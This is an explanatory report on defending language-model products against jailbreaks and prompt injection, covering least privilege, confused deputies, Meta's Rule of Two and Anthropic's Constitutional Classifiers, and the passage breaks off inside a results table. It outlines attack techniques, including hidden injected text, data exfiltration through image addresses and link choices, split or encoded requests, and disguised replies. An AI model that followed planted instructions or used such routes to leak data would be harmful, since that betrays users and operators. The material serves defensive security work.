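# Layered defences against jailbreaks: limiting what a session can reach, monitoring known attack patterns, and why filters do not last

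## What a jailbreak can obtain, and where defences can be placed

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation with which a user gets a language model to break the rules set by its developer or operator. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the operator is whoever builds a product on it, such as a shop with a customer-service chatbot. *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, written by Ho for Microsoft, gives the mild example of a customer coaxing such a chatbot into producing offensive content. A guardrail is any measure meant to keep a model within its rules. Some guardrails are part of the model's training, and some are written instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation. Others are filters, separate programs that inspect the model's inputs or outputs and block what they classify as unsafe.

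In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who plants instructions in something the model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Injected instructions can be written in white on a white background, or placed in an image, a plain text file or a tool's output.

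*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which defeat the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which defeat the intent of the user. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), instead classifies jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks" and notes that injected text often uses jailbreak techniques too. An earlier edition of its taxonomy put jailbreaking under prompt injection, which the software developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. The distinction is worth keeping because the user is often the victim of an injection, but for the defender both attacks result in a model that no longer follows its operator.

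They also exploit the same weakness, which is that nothing in a model's design enforces a boundary between commands and material to be read. The context, all the text a model can see when it produces a reply, consists of the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results. The model takes this in as one stream and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training can teach a model to favour the operator's words, but does not guarantee that it will, which is why David C calls models "inherently confusable" deputies, whose authority an outsider can use.

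### Knowledge, data and actions

An attacker's gain from a jailbreak depends on what the model knows and which systems it can reach. Some attackers want knowledge stored in the model's weights (the numbers set during training), such as how to write malware. The harm then depends on what they could have found elsewhere. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, illustrates this with the software flaw Log4Shell in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have rated as serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same output would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Weights can also contain personal details memorised from the training text, and researchers have extracted email addresses and phone numbers from models.

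Other attackers want data in the context, or data that the model's tools can fetch. NIST reports that a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the operators' hidden instructions from certain models, and similar requests can extract database rows that the model was only supposed to summarise. A jailbreaker can read the data in the model's reply, but a prompt injector doesn't see the reply and needs another way to get the data out. Microsoft (2025) lists several: an image whose web address carries the data to the attacker's server when the user's browser loads it, a link that the user clicks, and a tool that writes to a public page. Even whether the model called a tool can leak one bit of data.

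If the model has tools, the attacker may want it to take actions. A message that an assistant sends from a victim's account passes the usual checks for forged senders, because the account is genuine. An assistant that can run commands may run the attacker's commands with the user's own permissions. An agent is a system that plans and acts through tools with some independence. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) points out that the damage an agent can do grows directly with the powers its owner gave it. If the agent stores an injected instruction in its memory as a "fact", that instruction may steer later, unrelated sessions.

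Session reach means everything a session can read or do: the data in its context, the data its tools can fetch, and the actions those tools can take. An operator can limit this reach, for example by not connecting a chatbot to the payroll database, so that it cannot leak records from there whatever anyone types. But permission settings cannot remove what a model learned in training, so limiting reach protects data and actions and leaves knowledge in the weights exposed. A filter can try to catch attempts to exploit all three. Some of the disagreement about jailbreak defences comes from people having different targets in mind, with a company worried about its customer records, for instance, and a developer about biological weapons.

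For knowledge, the closest equivalent to limiting what a session can reach is removing dangerous material from the data before training. *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), finds this promising for complex harms, such as help with weapons, but less so for simple ones, such as offensive text. Developers cannot easily find all the dangerous material in a huge dataset. Some knowledge is also too useful to remove. Strong coding ability, for example, helps both defenders and attackers.

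### One request and the places to stop it

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to read the week's emails from suppliers, summarise them and pay any invoice that is due. One of the emails contains hidden text in which a stranger tells the assistant to pay a different account and send out a confidential contract.

This request meets two kinds of defence. Microsoft calls a defence probabilistic if it lowers the chance of an attack but may miss some instances, and any defence that relies on a model's judgement is probabilistic in this sense. A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary code enforces outside the model, and a well-designed one can guarantee that a particular attack fails.

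| Place | What happens there | What decides | What it can protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | The service confirms who is asking and what that account may use | Code, applying earlier human decisions | Knowledge, data, actions |
| Input filter | A classifier reads the request and any fetched text | A model | Knowledge, data, actions |
| System prompt | The operator's instructions tell the model what to do and what to disregard | The main model | Knowledge, data, actions |
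| Safety training | The model declines, or ignores planted instructions | The main model | Knowledge, data, actions |
| Tool and data permissions | The system allows, blocks or holds each attempt to fetch or act | Code, sometimes with the user's consent | Data, actions |
| Output filter | A classifier reads the reply; code may strip images and links | A model, plus code | Knowledge, data, and some actions |
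| Logging and review | Staff and software look for signs of attack | People, models and code | Mostly later sessions |

The account check is the only hard rule that limits access to knowledge in the weights, since a person who cannot use a model cannot question it. Developers can also offer different levels of access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The check does not help in the invoice case, because the worker is a genuine user and the attacker never logged in.

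The input filter has a better chance, provided it reads the emails as well as the worker's request. Microsoft's version, Prompt Shields, is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers for its Gemini assistant that can remove the malicious email and keep the rest, or block the whole response.

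If the hidden text gets past the filter, it enters the model's context alongside the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique marks the outside text to help the model tell them apart. It puts delimiters around the text, inserts a special character between the words, or encodes the whole passage, and the system prompt includes an instruction not to follow any commands found there. In safety training, developers show the model many attacks and train it to refuse or ignore them. Some developers also monitor the model's internal computations, or the reasoning it writes out before it answers. All of these defences still depend on how a model responds to text that an attacker may have written.

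If the earlier defences all fail and the assistant tries to pay the stranger, a "policy engine" can still block the payment. Díaz and colleagues describe this as code that intercepts each tool call before it runs. In their example, it blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Another rule stops the agent from emailing outsiders just after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. These rules apply even if the attacker has fooled the model, but they are crude. A fraudulent payment of $90 would go through without confirmation, and a simple rule cannot tell an email that does the worker's job from one that steals a contract. Asking a person to confirm the hard cases is less convenient, and how well it protects depends on how carefully that person checks them.

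Defences can also be placed between the assistant's reply and the user's screen. A second classifier may inspect the reply, and code can block some of the routes by which data could leak. Gemini does not load external images at all, which closes that route whatever prompt produced the image. It also removes suspicious links, but this protection is weaker because it depends on recognising a link as unsafe. The last defence is logging. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal one in its early stages, and the operator can then ban an account or repair the weakness. This may prevent later attacks, but it usually cannot undo one that has already succeeded.

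### Counting a filter's mistakes

Filters make two kinds of mistake, missing attacks and flagging harmless requests, and a single "accuracy" figure does not distinguish between them. For example, a filter might screen 10,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. If it catches 90 of the attacks and misses 10, its true positive rate is 90% and its false negative rate is 10%; these two rates always add up to 100%. If it also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless requests, its false positive rate is 1%.

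The filter flagged 189 requests, and more than half of them were harmless. Because attacks are rare, even a small error rate on ordinary traffic wrongly blocks many people.

A developer can change how many harmless requests a filter blocks and how many dangerous ones it misses by moving the threshold at which it acts. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the extra caution of blocking some requests it would prefer to allow so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made the margin for Claude Fable 5 larger than for previous models. As a result, the people whom the system switched to a less capable model included some with everyday health questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update that August cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. This is a large improvement for users, but the false negative rate, the share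 of dangerous requests that the filter misses, has to be measured separately.

The false negative rate measures single requests, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than this, and one who repeats a failed trick will do worse. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injections against major models released up to July 2025 succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten attempts. By the same calculation, if those attempts were independent, a success rate of just under 7% per attempt would produce that result.

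Defence in depth stacks several imperfect layers so that one can catch attacks another misses. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated. If both miss the same attacks, they will still miss 10% together. NIST warns that a filter built from a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attackers designed an attack to break each layer in turn. A different kind of layer, such as a permission enforced by code, is less likely to fail on the same inputs as the model.

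### Where to put the effort

Most large operators use nearly all of these layers. They have three competing views on which ones to rely on when the others fail.

One view is that defenders should assume some attacks will succeed, and keep sensitive data and powerful tools out of any session an attacker could steer. David C argues for this, and Microsoft's guidance to developers partly supports it. A second view is that filters can be made strong enough to help without being perfect, by raising the "difficulty, expense, and complexity" of an attack, as Google puts it. A third is that defenders can watch for known attack patterns and keep retraining their filters, so that protection keeps up as attacks and ordinary requests come to differ from the examples the filters were trained on.

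## The case for assuming failure and limiting what a session can reach

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argued that it is dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on databases that engineers now know how to prevent. Many security professionals first think of the two as similar, and he thinks this leads people to expect the same kind of fix for prompt injection.

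### Why the database cure does not carry over

Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types, such as a surname, directly into a command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it and passes the visitor's text to the database separately, as a value for the gap. The database never treats that text as an instruction, whatever it contains, so nobody has to recognise an attack to stop it. This works because a database already handles commands and values differently.

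A language model predicts each token from one undivided stream of text, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C thinks that detection, training and marking outside text all try to add this distinction to a technology that inherently lacks it. He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

That reasoning shows why nobody can promise a success rate of zero. Training might still reduce the rate to one attack in a hundred or one in a million, though without ever creating a boundary. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a successful attack could do, and David C focuses on limiting that harm. He wants developers to rely more on deterministic controls over what the system can do, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model. If the model can call tools, he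 says, they should assume that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He concludes that if the operator cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model at all.

Companies are now building language models into most of their applications, and he also fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, by which time much of the web relied on databases and few sites had protected themselves. Safer defaults came only after a decade of leaks.

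### The confused deputy

David C's phrase "inherently confusable deputy" adapts the older idea of a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than its user and that the user tricks into using that authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. They could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the bills because it had permission to write there.

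None of the obvious fixes worked. The compiler could have blocked writes to other directories, but customers had good reasons to write there. It could have blocked writes to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and the staff might add more. Tymshare's rule for when a program could open a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors", and each new exception either opened a security hole or broke a legitimate program. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from both the customer and Tymshare, with no way to keep the two separate.

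Tymshare then added a command that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using. This worked for the billing file, but the scheme became complicated because other programs needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are keys that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a key to the output file, and the compiler keeps its own key for the statistics. A customer without a key to the billing file can't direct the compiler's output there.

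A customer-service chatbot that runs on the operator's database account is in the compiler's position. A jailbreak is an attempt by a user with little authority to use the chatbot's greater authority. Once repaired, the compiler could be trusted to use one permission to write its statistics and the other to write the customer's output. But a jailbroken model might use the operator's authority for an attacker's request, so asking it to declare whose authority it is using gives little protection. It is safer not to give the session the operator's wider authority at all.

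### Rules for what a session may hold

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task needs. For language models, the hard part is deciding whose permissions should count. David C discusses a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes.

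In the invoice example, a supplier may send a bill and perhaps ask whether it has gone through, but may not pay itself or open the company's contracts. A session that reads suppliers' emails should therefore be unable to make payments or open contracts, and the payment should go through a separate step that the email's text cannot influence. If the rule is applied strictly, a session that has read text from several people keeps only the permissions they all share. After reading one email from a stranger, it can do only what a stranger may do, which in most companies is almost nothing.

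If the session has read a confidential contract before it opens the stranger's email, removing its access to the contract store will not protect the contract, which is already in the context. The operator then has to close the routes by which the contract's contents could leave the session.

In a jailbreak, the user is the untrusted party, so the session should have only the user's permissions and none of the operator's wider ones. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a store of documents and copies the best matches into the context. If the search runs on the operator's account and the model then decides what the user may see, a jailbreak can reveal confidential passages that are already in the context. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists "Authorize Before Retrieval" among the recommendations of the Open Worldwide Application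 Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks.

Checking access after the search but before the text reaches the model is better, though this can still leak information. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a guide from a security training company, explains that these searches often run across every customer's documents before the application applies its access rules. The application may then discard the forbidden documents, but the number of results, their scores and the response time can still reveal something about them. Limiting the search to documents the user may read is safer.

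OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, describes how to carry the user's identity through such a system. When someone gives an agent a task, the system creates a digital pass, called a token, tied to that person and task. The agent's software exchanges this pass for narrower, short-lived ones, each valid for a specific resource and action. The database or payment service then independently checks whether to accept the pass. Credentials stay outside the model's context, so the model cannot repeat them to an attacker.

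Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen pass is useful, but an attacker can still use it until it expires. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent may leave passes it has already obtained valid, and that cancelling a pass does not halt work already under way. After an attack, the operator has to both stop the agent and cancel its passes.

The same reasoning applies to the system prompt. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) advises developers not to treat it as a secret or a security control, and to keep passwords, access keys and database details out of it. In one example, a bank chatbot's prompt states that customers may move at most $5,000 a day. A jailbreak can remove that limit if only the prompt enforces it, but if the bank's payment software enforces it, an attacker who reads the prompt still cannot exceed it. OWASP adds that an attacker can work out many of a prompt's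 rules from the chatbot's responses, without seeing the prompt. For jobs that need several levels of access, OWASP recommends several agents, each with only the access its part requires.

In August 2026 OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of risks for language-model applications. It widened the entry on system prompts to "hidden context exposure", which covers everything in the context that users are not meant to see, including descriptions of the available tools. According to an SC Media (2026) article produced with OWASP, developers should assume that outsiders can discover all of it.

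### Three capabilities to keep apart

Some rules concern permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, the attacker can't get instructions into the session, or the data can't leave it.

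Willison's example is a tool that connected agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The tool could read public issue reports, which anyone can file. It could also read private code and propose changes that others could see. Programmers commonly want each of these abilities, but together they gave an attacker a way to obtain the private code.

When researchers reported such flaws, vendors usually closed the outbound route. That fix doesn't protect a user who combines one company's email reader with another's web tool, since neither company controls the combination. Willison worries particularly about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, because it makes it easy to combine tools this way.

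Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check.

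This is broader than Willison's trifecta, because the third property includes changing things as well as sending data out. An attacker can delete files or move money without sending any data out. Meta illustrates the choices with an assistant that manages someone's email. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, which keeps the attacker's text out. It could run in a test environment with no real inbox to steal from. Or it could read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or only after its owner approves the draft.

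An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. An assistant that reads the web and a private inbox but cannot send anything can still give its owner a false summary that an attacker wrote. Whether an agent has the second property depends on what its operator counts as sensitive. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design may satisfy it and still fail, for instance when users approve warnings without reading them.

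Neither rule gives an operator much choice when the attacker is the user. The untrusted content is whatever the user types and the outbound channel is the chatbot's reply, and a chatbot needs both to work. The operator can still limit the private data and powerful tools available to the session.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's list also supports this approach. HackerDNA reports that the list recommends checking for Willison's trifecta before deployment, and quotes the project leads' advice to build systems so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". Excessive agency, the risk from giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third.

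There is less recorded harm than this consensus might suggest. OWASP's team collected 7,714 AI-related incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The incidents counted for about 25% of the ranking, and practitioners' votes for the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection, which came first, would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to block it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but a defender of filters could take the same gap as evidence that current defences work, or that few criminals have tried it so far. The case for limiting reach rests more on how models work and on researchers' demonstrations than on recorded harm.

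### A support assistant with 200,000 customer records

A company with 200,000 customers, each with one record in a database, could build its support assistant in two ways. Under design A, the assistant's database account can read every record, and a filter stops 99% of attacks. Under design B, the database accepts only a token that identifies the logged-in customer, and returns only that customer's record. The login system issues the token, and the model cannot alter it.

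A single successful jailbreak gives the attacker access to the whole table in design A, but only to their own record in design B, and they could probably have read most of that record on the account page.

Now suppose the attacker makes 1,000 attempts, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter in design A. On average, ten succeed. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%, and it passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Suppose design B has no filter and all 1,000 attempts succeed. The attacker still gets only one record, and opening more accounts would add only the records of those accounts.

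| | Design A: whole table, 99% filter | Design B: one customer's token, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Records the session can read | 200,000 | 1 |
| Exposed by one successful jailbreak | Up to 200,000 | The attacker's own |
| Successes in 1,000 attempts | About 10 | Up to 1,000 |
| Chance that other customers' records are within reach | About 99.996% | None, if the database check works |

This is why Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. An attacker who can keep trying will find the remaining 1%. To keep the chance that any of 1,000 attempts succeeds below 1%, the filter in design A would have to stop about 99.999% of attempts. These figures again assume independent attempts, and an attacker who adapts could need far fewer.

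Design A could be less bad than the table suggests. If its database tool returned at most 100 records per call and allowed 20 calls per session, one jailbreak would expose up to 2,000 records, and ten would expose up to 20,000, a tenth of the records. But those caps are a step towards design B, because they limit what a session can reach whether or not the filter works.

Design B caps the loss in each session, but it would still benefit from a filter to reduce the number of sessions compromised. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a product review that the assistant reads in sessions with 1,000 different customers, and the assistant can send data out. Each successful injection would expose that customer's record. Without a filter, the attacker could collect 1,000 records. With a filter that stops 99% of the attempts, the expected number is ten.

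The protection in design B also depends on where the customer's identity comes from. A tool might accept a customer number from the model and then query the database with an account that can read everything. It would look much the same in ordinary use, but a jailbroken model could supply someone else's number. This repeats the mistake at Tymshare, where the compiler used its own authority to act on a file name supplied by the customer. HackerDNA describes a similar problem, a tool connected to an account with far more access than its feature needs, as the most common one in real deployments.

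The token also leaves some things the company cares about unprotected. A customer may jailbreak the assistant to obtain a refund, which requires access only to the customer's own record. The limit on refunds therefore has to be in the payment software, like the bank's transfer limit.

Access is harder to limit when the assistant serves the company's own support staff, because an employee may legitimately open any customer's record. Tying the session to the employee's identity would put all 200,000 records back within reach. OpenAI advises tying access to the task as well as the person, which would limit the session to the record of the customer whose case is open. If that customer's message contained an injection, the damage would then be limited to their own record.

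### What the limits cost

An obvious objection to these rules is that they make an assistant much less useful. People want an assistant that reads whatever arrives, knows their affairs and acts on their behalf, which are the three properties in Meta's list. An email assistant that reads only trusted senders will miss the first message from a new client, and one that asks before every reply saves less time. Meta concedes that its rule is a poor fit for some highly sought-after uses, such as a background process with nobody available to approve its actions. OpenAI warns that controls that hinder legitimate work can push staff towards tools their employer does not oversee. A strict rule could therefore leave a company more exposed than a looser one.

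One reply is that much of a session's reach is unnecessary. A customer who asks about a late delivery loses nothing under design B, because the answer doesn't require anyone else's record. The assistant can no longer answer questions about many customers, such as how many have reported the same fault, but the company could have ordinary code compute that figure and give the assistant the total.

When restrictions would reduce what an assistant can do, their proponents look for the one that reduces it least. Willison thinks this usually means restricting the outbound channel, since an assistant that cannot send data to arbitrary addresses can still do most of its work. OpenAI took this approach in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT that became available to eligible users in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests by fixed rules and does not try to keep injected text away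 from the model. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said that the mode removes some functionality and is meant for people at elevated risk. Willison welcomed it but noted that its existence implies weaker protection in ChatGPT's default settings, which most people use.

Proponents also suggest dividing the work. In OpenAI's guide, a coding agent may read a private repository, run tests and propose a fix, but cannot merge the fix into the main code. Meta allows an agent's permissions to change partway through a session. The agent could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Researchers have built and tested more elaborate designs of this kind, including CaMeL.

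Outbound limits must be designed carefully, as two cases in Willison's collection show. Anthropic let its Claude assistant open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared as links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site where the assistant's choice of links spelled out private details, and used it to recover a user's name, home city and employer. Salesforce allowed its agent to load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired, and the researchers who noticed registered it. Both companies fixed the flaws. Anthropic removed the assistant's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched, and rewording the attack will not restore that ability. A patched filter offers less assurance, because the attacker can look for another phrasing.

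Human approval is less reliable than the Rule of Two needs it to be. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked for permission as it worked. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that its "auto mode", in which an automated check decides instead of the user, would have blocked 89%. The result suggests that an approval step that appears every few minutes gives very little protection. It may not apply to rare approvals, because people probably pay less attention to a stream of routine requests than to a single request to confirm a large payment.

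The same announcement contained the best evidence against this view. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator hired by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The uncertainty is larger than that because there were only 72 distinct scenarios. Even so, a rate near 0.4% would greatly weaken the claim that model-based defences let through too many attacks to be reliable, at least for operators who could survive an occasional loss.

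Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved, but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any automated check could catch a malicious software package that a project's own instructions presented as a routine part of testing. He still preferred to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm. Meta hopes to use oversight agents for work that cannot be arranged that way and leaves no time for human approval. Oversight agents are also AI systems, so the safety of that work would still depend on how often a model's judgement fails.

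## The case for filters strong enough to deter

Limiting what a session can reach doesn't protect the knowledge in a model's weights, so a developer has to rely on safety training and filters to keep dangerous answers from the people it gives access to. People who favour filters argue that even an imperfect one is worth having, because it makes an attack take more skill, time and money, and some attackers will give up or get caught before they succeed.

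This reasoning fits some harms better than others. In the earlier example, one successful jailbreak could expose 200,000 customer records, but someone trying to make a chemical weapon needs many correct answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a novice gains an expert's abilities only if the model's answers are reliable, since the novice cannot check them. The answers must also cover the great majority of the steps in enough detail to act on. The researchers therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are reusable techniques that work on most forbidden requests in a field.

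They illustrate the benefit with a simple model of a ten-step process. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six questions out of ten, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a partial answer otherwise. If the steps are independent, the chance of a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A real attacker could rephrase a question or look up a missing step elsewhere, so the true protection is probably much smaller.

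### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic begin with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while the forbidden list includes acquiring, purifying or scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. To limit false positives, the allowed list gives the filter examples of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

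A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests in all these categories, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and contractors supply ordinary harmless requests. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

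These examples train two filters. One, the input classifier, is a language model that reads the whole prompt and decides whether to block it. It also learns to block prompts that try to set up a code with the main model, since a coded reply might get past the other filter.

After each token the main model produces, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if that estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore start reading without waiting for a check of the finished text.

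Training this second filter is harder because each example has only one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole reply. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores after each token, the prediction that the training compares with the label at token t is

(1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω starts at 0, so at first each token's own score counts. It rises steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, and after that only the highest score so far counts. This matches how the filter works in use, where a single high score ends the reply. Training on the highest score from the start could be unstable, because only one token in each stretch of text would affect what the filter learns.

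### What attackers achieved against the first version

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Over two months, they tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions were answered.

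A language model graded each reply against the answers of a model without safeguards. A reply passed if its score for relevant detail was at least half the score of those answers. Participants learned which of their replies had passed and could then resubmit once, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Many of the partial successes exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was almost harmless, and others obtained very long replies that happened to mention enough of the right terms.

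One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. A filter that strict should be hard to beat, so the result is weak evidence that a usable filter would be.

Willison objected instead to the goal of finding a single jailbreak that worked on every question. He thought a technique that worked on only some of them would still reveal worrying gaps. Whether he is right depends on how much the attacker already knows, since a trained chemist may be missing only one step, while a novice who needs every step gains little from half the answers.

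Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version of the classifiers from a smaller model, with an expanded list of allowed content and adjusted thresholds. They ran a static test, which replays a fixed list of attacks, using 5,681 synthetic jailbreak attempts involving questions about chemical weapons. The attempts used techniques left out of the training examples, and all had worked on a model without safeguards. With safety training alone, 86% of the attempts succeeded, compared with fewer than 5% when the classifiers were added.

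The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions, so it mostly affected people with a legitimate interest in chemistry.

Another comparison used prompts from the bounty programme. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and about 14% against the ordinary model. An input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers were low because participants had heavily altered the questions to get past the filters. Even so, the filters made a far larger difference than safety training.

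A public test ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's own paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants passed at least one question. They held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. The successful methods included encodings, role-play and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones.

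Attackers in this challenge had two advantages that real attackers would lack. An automated grader told them whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate users who kept setting them off. But the 3,700 hours overstate the work the jailbreak took, because they include the time of everyone who failed, and the winning team needed at most a week.

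### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, scatter them through a longer text, and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model disguise its reply so that it looked harmless to a filter that checked the reply without the request.

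These attacks also make the model's answers worse, because it has to work with disguised text. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one such attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. An attacker may get past the filter and still receive bad instructions. The researchers were worried by the gap between the two results, since it suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

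The first repair was an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. A recipe that mentions "food flavourings" looks suspicious if the request has defined those words as chemicals. This filter cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair. To save money, the researchers added a cheaper classifier that screens everything first and passes on only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic. The cheaper classifier does not refuse anything itself, so many false alarms are acceptable.

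The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, at each token. The probe multiplies these activations by learned weights and adds the results to produce a harmfulness score. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

Training the probe was difficult because most harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If two exchanges share an innocent opening and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training pushes the probe's estimate of harm for that opening towards 50%. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, and averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger the probe.

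When the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. The combination works well because the two make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, another external classifier's scores agreed more closely with the larger classifier's than the probe's did.

Cunningham and colleagues had people try to get each version to answer eight weapons questions. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

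| Version | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
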